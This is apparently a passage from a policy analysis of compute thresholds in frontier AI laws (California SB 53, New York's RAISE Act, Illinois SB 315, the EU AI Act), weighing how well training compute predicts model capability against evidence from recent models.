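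The committee papers do link compute to capability. The California State Assembly's analysis of September 2025 describes SB 53 as aimed at "the most powerful and expensive models", whose developers use an extraordinary amount of compute. The California Legislature's Senate floor analysis quotes a supporting statement that companies using more than 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models. Both analyses assume that power and expense go together, but they offer no evidence for it and don't have the force of law.

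### What counts as a frontier model

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must be trained on broad data, be "designed for generality of output" and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law therefore does not cover a weather-forecasting model, however much compute it uses, which addresses one objection to SB 1047. It also does not cover a specialized biological model, even though biological weapons are among the risks it names.

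SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." by the developer. So the law covers a model even if it passes 10^26 operations only when the stages are added together. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 left that case unclear. SB 53 doesn't specify whether to count compute used to generate synthetic data, which could decide whether the law applies to a model near the threshold. The European Commission generally counts this compute when the data stays private.

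The law has no separate threshold for fine-tuning another company's model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to do so. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own. The resulting model is above the threshold, but the company's own training is below it, so on the most natural reading the company is not a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have made it responsible for the new model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

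### A yearly review that aims at the frontier

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. An earlier version of the bill, described in the Senate floor analysis, would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope.

The department's task is to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which calls for a higher threshold as leading developers use more compute. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as protection against the law gradually covering more developers than the Legislature intended.

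A standard based on danger could require lowering the threshold rather than raising it. If the department found in 2028 that models trained with 10^26 operations could help build biological weapons, while the leading models used 10^28, its instructions would still favor raising the threshold, which would release the developers of the smaller models from the law. SB 1047 would have required the state agency to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as dangerous, but SB 53 does not list that factor.

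The department must instead consider federal and international thresholds, the views of interested groups, and whether a definition is simple, easy for outsiders to verify and possible to apply before training. The last three criteria closely match the practical considerations in the governor's report, and they favor compute over capability tests. The department could still recommend a different measure, but it would have to justify giving up early notice for a test that requires a finished model.

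### Adding a revenue test

In July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. By September the bill had two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Frontier developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers.

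A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report regularly to the state on risks from using its models internally. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

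The revenue test selects companies, not models. These invented cases show how it works:

| Largest model | Revenue, including affiliates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 operations | $200 million | Frontier developer |
| 3 × 10^26 operations | $5 billion | Large frontier developer |
| 5 × 10^25 operations | $100 billion | Outside the law |

Even if the first two companies had trained identical models, only the second would have to publish a safety framework. If the first company's revenue grew to $600 million, it would take on the same duties the next year, even if its model hadn't changed. Revenue therefore isn't a proxy for a model's capability. It indicates whether a company can afford to comply and, more roughly, how widely customers use its products, though revenue from unrelated businesses also counts.

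Because of this second test, it matters less whether compute measures capability. A small developer that trains a harmless model with more than 10^26 operations has to do little more than publish a web page and report serious incidents. This fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude proxy should have light consequences. Large developers have heavier duties, but they start by setting their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing their models against them. Compute and revenue determine which companies must do this assessment, and the safeguards a company's framework calls for depend on the results.

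SB 53's revenue threshold also avoids a problem with the cost floor in SB 1047, which would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. Under SB 53, cheaper computing brings more developers above 10^26 operations, but those with little revenue face only the lighter tier of requirements.

Bommasani and colleagues had warned against general measures of company size. The compute test addresses half of their objection, because a rich company in another industry has no duties until it trains a frontier model. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could still train one of the most capable models in the world and stay in the lighter tier. It would not have to report on the risks of using that model internally, even though a company may have little revenue precisely because it keeps its best model to itself.

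Compute still sets the lower limit of SB 53's coverage. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside the law however capable it is, and no official can designate it individually, a power the EU AI Act gives the European Commission.

### New York drops its test for smaller models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined covered models differently, as those above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that it also covered certain smaller models with similar or equivalent capabilities if their compute cost more than $5 million. This second category could have included distilled models.

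Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and defines a frontier model in the same words as SB 53, which removes the route for smaller models. The amendment also changes who counts as a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's revenue test replaced the original test, which was total spending of more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A laboratory that spends heavily on training but earns little is therefore no longer a large developer, though it could have been under the original test.

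New York's amended act has ten findings, most of them close copies of California's, and none mentions compute. The legislature left out California's finding on tracking the frontier and its admission that models behind the frontier may become dangerous, so New York's findings explain the threshold even less than California's do. The act exempts accredited universities in New York that are doing academic research, regardless of what their models can do.

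From 2028, an office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year and include any recommended updates to the law. It doesn't have to review the threshold specifically. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly allow it to change the threshold.

### Illinois adds audits but no reasons

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act repeats California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test, but has no legislative findings. Another Illinois bill contained findings like California's, and a third, *SB3312*, would have required a state department to review the definitions. SB 315 requires only a yearly report, starting in 2029,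 with any recommended updates. The House voted 110 to 0 for the bill, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed it and met the related duties. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The act therefore places a heavier burden than California's law on the same companies, which it identifies by the same two numerical thresholds.

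Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. The matching definitions make compliance easier but could make the threshold harder to update. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, its law would no longer cover a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations, but New York and Illinois would still regulate that developer until their legislatures raised their thresholds too.

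## How the assumption has held up on models built since

Since lawmakers chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations in 2023 and early 2024, developers have trained much larger models, learned to get more from each operation and moved effort into later stages of training. Among these newer models, compute thresholds have missed some capable ones that used little compute and covered some ordinary ones that used a lot. Moving a threshold to reduce one of these errors increases the other.

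### Four models and three thresholds

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is also Epoch AI's estimate. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the American one. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, the run would have cost about $54 million, so the model also falls short of SB 1047's $100 million floor. Only the AI Act covers it.

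DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the American one, and none of the three texts covers the model. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on it. According to Erben and colleagues, the later training stages used about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which brings the total to roughly 4.1 × 10^24 operations. That is still less than half the EU threshold, although DeepSeek reported that R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1.

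ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times Executive Order 14110's threshold for biological models. On a literal reading, the order covered ESM3 but not DeepSeek-V3, which used three times as much compute. The AI Act's presumption doesn't apply to ESM3, which used about a tenth of the threshold compute and probably isn't general-purpose. SB 1047 would not have covered it either.

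All three texts cover xAI's Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based on the training time, the available hardware and statements from the company. That is 46 times the EU threshold and 4.6 times the threshold in the two American texts. The run would have taken about 330 million chip-hours, or $660 million at $2 each. SB 1047's cost floor would have excluded Grok-3 only if a chip-hour had cost about 30 cents or less.

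| Model | Operations | AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ESM3 | About 10^24 | Not covered | Covered as a biological model | Not covered |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Grok-3's entry under the executive order is partly hypothetical, because xAI released the model in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations, so the order's general threshold never applied to a released model that Epoch could identify. However, the reporting duty also covered planned and ongoing training runs.

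### Counts and growth rates

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative.

Epoch rates only nine of the list's 33 compute estimates as high-precision, with 14 rated low-precision and ten speculative. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute was known. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that the two are related.

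Epoch ran a better test of this method, leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from its benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. Compute and scores were therefore correlated among these models, but too weakly to show which side of a threshold a nearby model was on. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its compute. Epoch didn't apply the method to reasoning models because the relation between compute and scores may differ for them.

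The compute used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, or doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. At fivefold a year, frontier training compute rises from the EU threshold to the American thresholds in about 17 months.

The two best-known data points fit the trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and Grok-3 used 22 times as many 23 months later, which is growth of almost exactly fivefold a year. Extrapolating that rate to the end of 2026 gives a largest run of about 9 × 10^27 operations, some 900 times the EU threshold. The largest run Epoch has identified is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, but the developers of many leading models don't disclose enough for a direct estimate.

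The number of models above a fixed threshold should also rise quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its count of notable models excludes many smaller or obscure ones and treats a base model and its later variants as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single entry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models crossing each threshold every year than the year before.

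In Epoch's median scenario for 2030, a threshold kept at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover only 11 notable models a year, compared with 235 above 10^26 FLOP. The counts therefore rise because the threshold is fixed, and the rise doesn't by itself show that the extra models are harmless.

### What a fixed number of operations buys

Scaling laws relate compute to loss for a given training method, and methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They fitted scaling laws, with an added term for progress over time, to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections.

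Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public dataset, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44 over six years. At that rate, the compute needed halved every 13 months, which is near the slow end of the earlier estimate.

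Neither result applies directly to models near the thresholds. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU threshold. They warn that carefully filtered data may matter less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. They also think better training recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, an effect that experiments on small models can't measure.

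Even the slow estimate matters over the life of a law. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a 2023 training run three years later.

| Compute halves every | To match 10^25 | To match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

At the central rate, a developer in late 2026 could match the 2023 performance of a 10^26-operation run with less than half the compute set by the EU threshold. At the slowest rate, the developer would need about a sixth of the original compute, still far below the threshold in SB 1047 and the executive order.

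The leading developers also benefit from better methods. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, each operation becomes 2.8 times as productive over a year. If the developers' compute also grows fivefold in that year, their "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods, grows about 14-fold. A legal count of operations measures only the fivefold growth.

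Patel and Han's finding about data is especially awkward for the 6ND rule, because D counts tokens regardless of quality. Two models with the same N and D fall on the same side of a threshold even if one was trained on carefully selected text and the other on raw web pages. The experiment also suggests that the dataset mattered most among the conditions Google attached in 2023 to the link between size and capability, at least for small models.

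Developers also use compute for goals other than minimizing loss. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models use up to 100 times more training data per parameter than the Chinchilla recipe, and DeepSeek-V3, with 400 tokens per active parameter, used about 20 times more. Some of the compute in such a run goes toward making the model cheaper to run, and the operation count doesn't distinguish it from compute that makes the model more capable.

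### Reasoning training

A model's ability now depends heavily on what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but very different capability scores. The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 also differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

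Across the industry, capability growth sped up in this period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes a similar change in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length had been doubling every seven months, but among models released in 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months.

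Epoch describes training compute as growing at a steady fivefold a year since 2020, so compute did not speed up when capability did. This is evidence against treating compute as a stable measure of capability. It is not evidence that the two are unrelated, since compute was still growing very fast.

How much reasoning training weakens a compute threshold depends on which compute the threshold counts. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large models that they knew of. The same paper cites estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, 1% more compute after pretraining could improve a model as much as several hundred percent more training compute.

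The cumulative counts in the AI Act and SB 53 are better designed in this respect, because they include reinforcement learning. But adding up the operations corrects only part of the error. R1's later training stages raised DeepSeek's total under the AI Act by a quarter, to 4.1 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold. If those stages improved R1 as much as even a fivefold increase in pretraining would have, it would perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

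### Compute spent when someone uses the model

Reasoning models also improve their answers by working longer on each question. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported results on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring function chose among 1,000. Its weights, and therefore its training compute, were the same in all three cases.

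These operations don't count toward the threshold in any of the legal texts, and counting them would hardly help, because a user can noticeably improve a model's performance with too few operations to change any rounded training total. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10^10 for DeepSeek-V3. If a user asks for 1,000 answers of 20,000 tokens each and keeps the best, the model performs about 1.5 × 10^18 operations. One H100 chip can do roughly that many in an hour, for about $2. Training the model took two million times as many.

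According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), one of the main threats to compute thresholds is that a model's capabilities, and so its risk, can change without further training. Its examples include letting a model reason in steps, sampling many answers and giving the model documents to search. A regulator could respond by testing models under generous conditions, with long reasoning and many attempts, but that would be a rule about evaluation, not compute.

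### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining began to matter again at OpenAI after three years in which most of its models' improvement came from post-training. In a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain used OpenAI's measurements of how well 13 models released since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. They fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity, or loss, and let the data determine where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in under six months as it did in the previous three years.

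Growth in compute alone could not plausibly produce such a change under the 2020 scaling law, in which loss falls by a fixed percentage each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. If the slower decline came from compute growing fivefold a year, a decline 7.1 times as fast would need compute to grow by a factor of 5^7.1, or about 90,000, each year.

That supposition may be wrong for OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commentator gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, the sharp bend came from OpenAI fixing the problem, applying two years of accumulated research at once and using chips it already had. This fits the timing, but gw offers it as the default explanation, not as established fact. The measurements are also open to question. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small and that the figures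 may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

The explanations have different consequences for a fixed threshold. If better methods caused most of the fall, training with 10^25 operations produces a much better model in late 2026 than it did a year earlier, and smaller developers will be able to build such a model below the threshold as the methods spread. If OpenAI was mostly catching up with larger runs, compute still accounts for much of the improvement, but the runs involved are probably already far above both thresholds. A cutoff at 10^25 or 10^26 is then still in roughly the right place relative to small developers, but regulators would get no warning from it of a jump in the large developers' models.

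The jump in loss has not yet produced an equal jump in measured capability. On December 5, METR offered a hypothesis to explain the gap, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It suggested that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, so a model may get better at predicting the next token without getting equally better at long reasoning. If that is right, even an accurate forecast of loss from compute would be a poor forecast of what a reasoning model can do.

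### Capable models below the thresholds

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a capable model that the compute thresholds miss, but probably not the only one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were likely trained with fewer than 10^25 operations because of their size. Distilled models can also stay below the EU threshold, because the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model they learn from.

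Specialized models are a more lasting gap. Epoch looked for models at 10^25 operations in biology, audio and game-playing and found none. A general threshold at that level therefore misses every publicly known specialized biological model, whatever it can do. This gap already existed when lawmakers chose the numbers, so better algorithms didn't cause it. Only the executive order's biological threshold addressed it.

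When a capable model falls below a compute threshold, how much that matters depends on whether the law targets the frontier or a fixed danger. In late 2026, the AI Act can leave out a model that matches GPT-4 with a twentieth of its compute, because that model is no longer near the frontier. SB 1047 defined critical harms in absolute terms. Under a law of that kind, the newer model matters at least as much as GPT-4 did, since more developers can afford to build it.

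R1 is a harder case for the AI Act because it was close to the leading models when it came out. The Commission could have designated such a model once its power to do so took effect in August 2025.

### Ordinary models above the thresholds

Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical compute estimate, 19 used less than 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under a tenth of the total for Grok-3, the largest run. These 19 include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which were once among the best models in the world, as well as models that were never at that level, such as Aramco's Metabrain at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

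Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's capability index in November 2026. In Epoch AI's table of record-holders, o3 scored about 147 in April 2025. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so o3 is nearly two years behind, and GPT-4o is further behind still. If either was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch believes, the AI Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models, which is now plainly false.

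The list also contains three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. The Commission's guidelines class such models as probably general-purpose, so the Act presumes they have the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, although a video generator can't write an exploit or plan an experiment. Video models may pose other dangers, but the operation count doesn't measure those.

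Raising the threshold to 10^26, as the study by Erben and colleagues recommends, would remove 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates, leaving Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. It would also move the threshold further from R1. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, another option in that study, would have put it at 4.6 × 10^25 operations after Grok-3's release. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, would have stayed above it with an estimated 5.0 × 10^25, while Anthropic's much newer and more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have fallen below it at 3.4 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be off by a factor of three, so the order of these two models isn't certain, but a regulator working from public information would have had the same uncertainty.

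### Hooker's case and the defense of a first filter

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). She pointed out that some small models beat larger ones, and that developers can improve a model after training, or while it runs, in ways that a count of training compute misses.

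Heim and Koessler replied in the same year that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. In their view, compute should only be used to select models for a closer look, so that regulators can see what developers are building and developers put enough effort into understanding the risks. Capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They accept that a regulator may require precautions based on compute alone, as long as it can lift any that prove unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues also consider capability the better proxy for risk, and compute useful mainly because developers can forecast it early.

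Later evidence about compute and capability mostly supports Hooker. R1 and the small OpenAI models are the kind of exception Hooker described, and o1's results on repeated attempts confirm the point about use. Heim and Koessler expected rising efficiency to weaken the proxy gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. The shift to reasoning models took about a year, and the bend in OpenAI's loss curve, if real, is even sharper. Their advice to count only pretraining compute has held up worst. Lorica describes Anthropic's concern that limits on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A legal threshold on pretraining compute would create the same incentive.

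Nobody has the evidence to settle Hooker's separate prediction that the thresholds will fail to reduce risk. The executive order lasted 15 months, SB 1047 never took effect, and the Commission gained its full enforcement powers only in August 2026. No known catastrophe has come from a model either above or below a threshold, so the lack of one below offers little reassurance.

Heim and Koessler's argument about timing has held up better, because developers still know their planned compute before they train. Among the alternatives, loss comes closest to being known in advance, since developers can forecast it from small runs. Pachocki hopes it will inform shared safety standards. A METR commentator quoted by Mowshowitz considers it a better basis for limits than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. But loss depends on the test data and on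 how a model divides text into tokens, so regulators can't yet compare it across companies as easily as they can compare the number of operations.

A first filter can still work if many ordinary models fall above the line, since most of them will pass the test that follows, but not if many dangerous models fall below it, since nobody tests those. Heim and Koessler's defense therefore works best against the complaint that thresholds cover too much, which was the main complaint of SB 1047's industry critics, and is weaker against R1 and ESM3. They partly allow for this, saying that regulators should add other measures as scaling laws cease to hold and compute becomes a worse proxy, and they leave some low-compute dangers to other laws.
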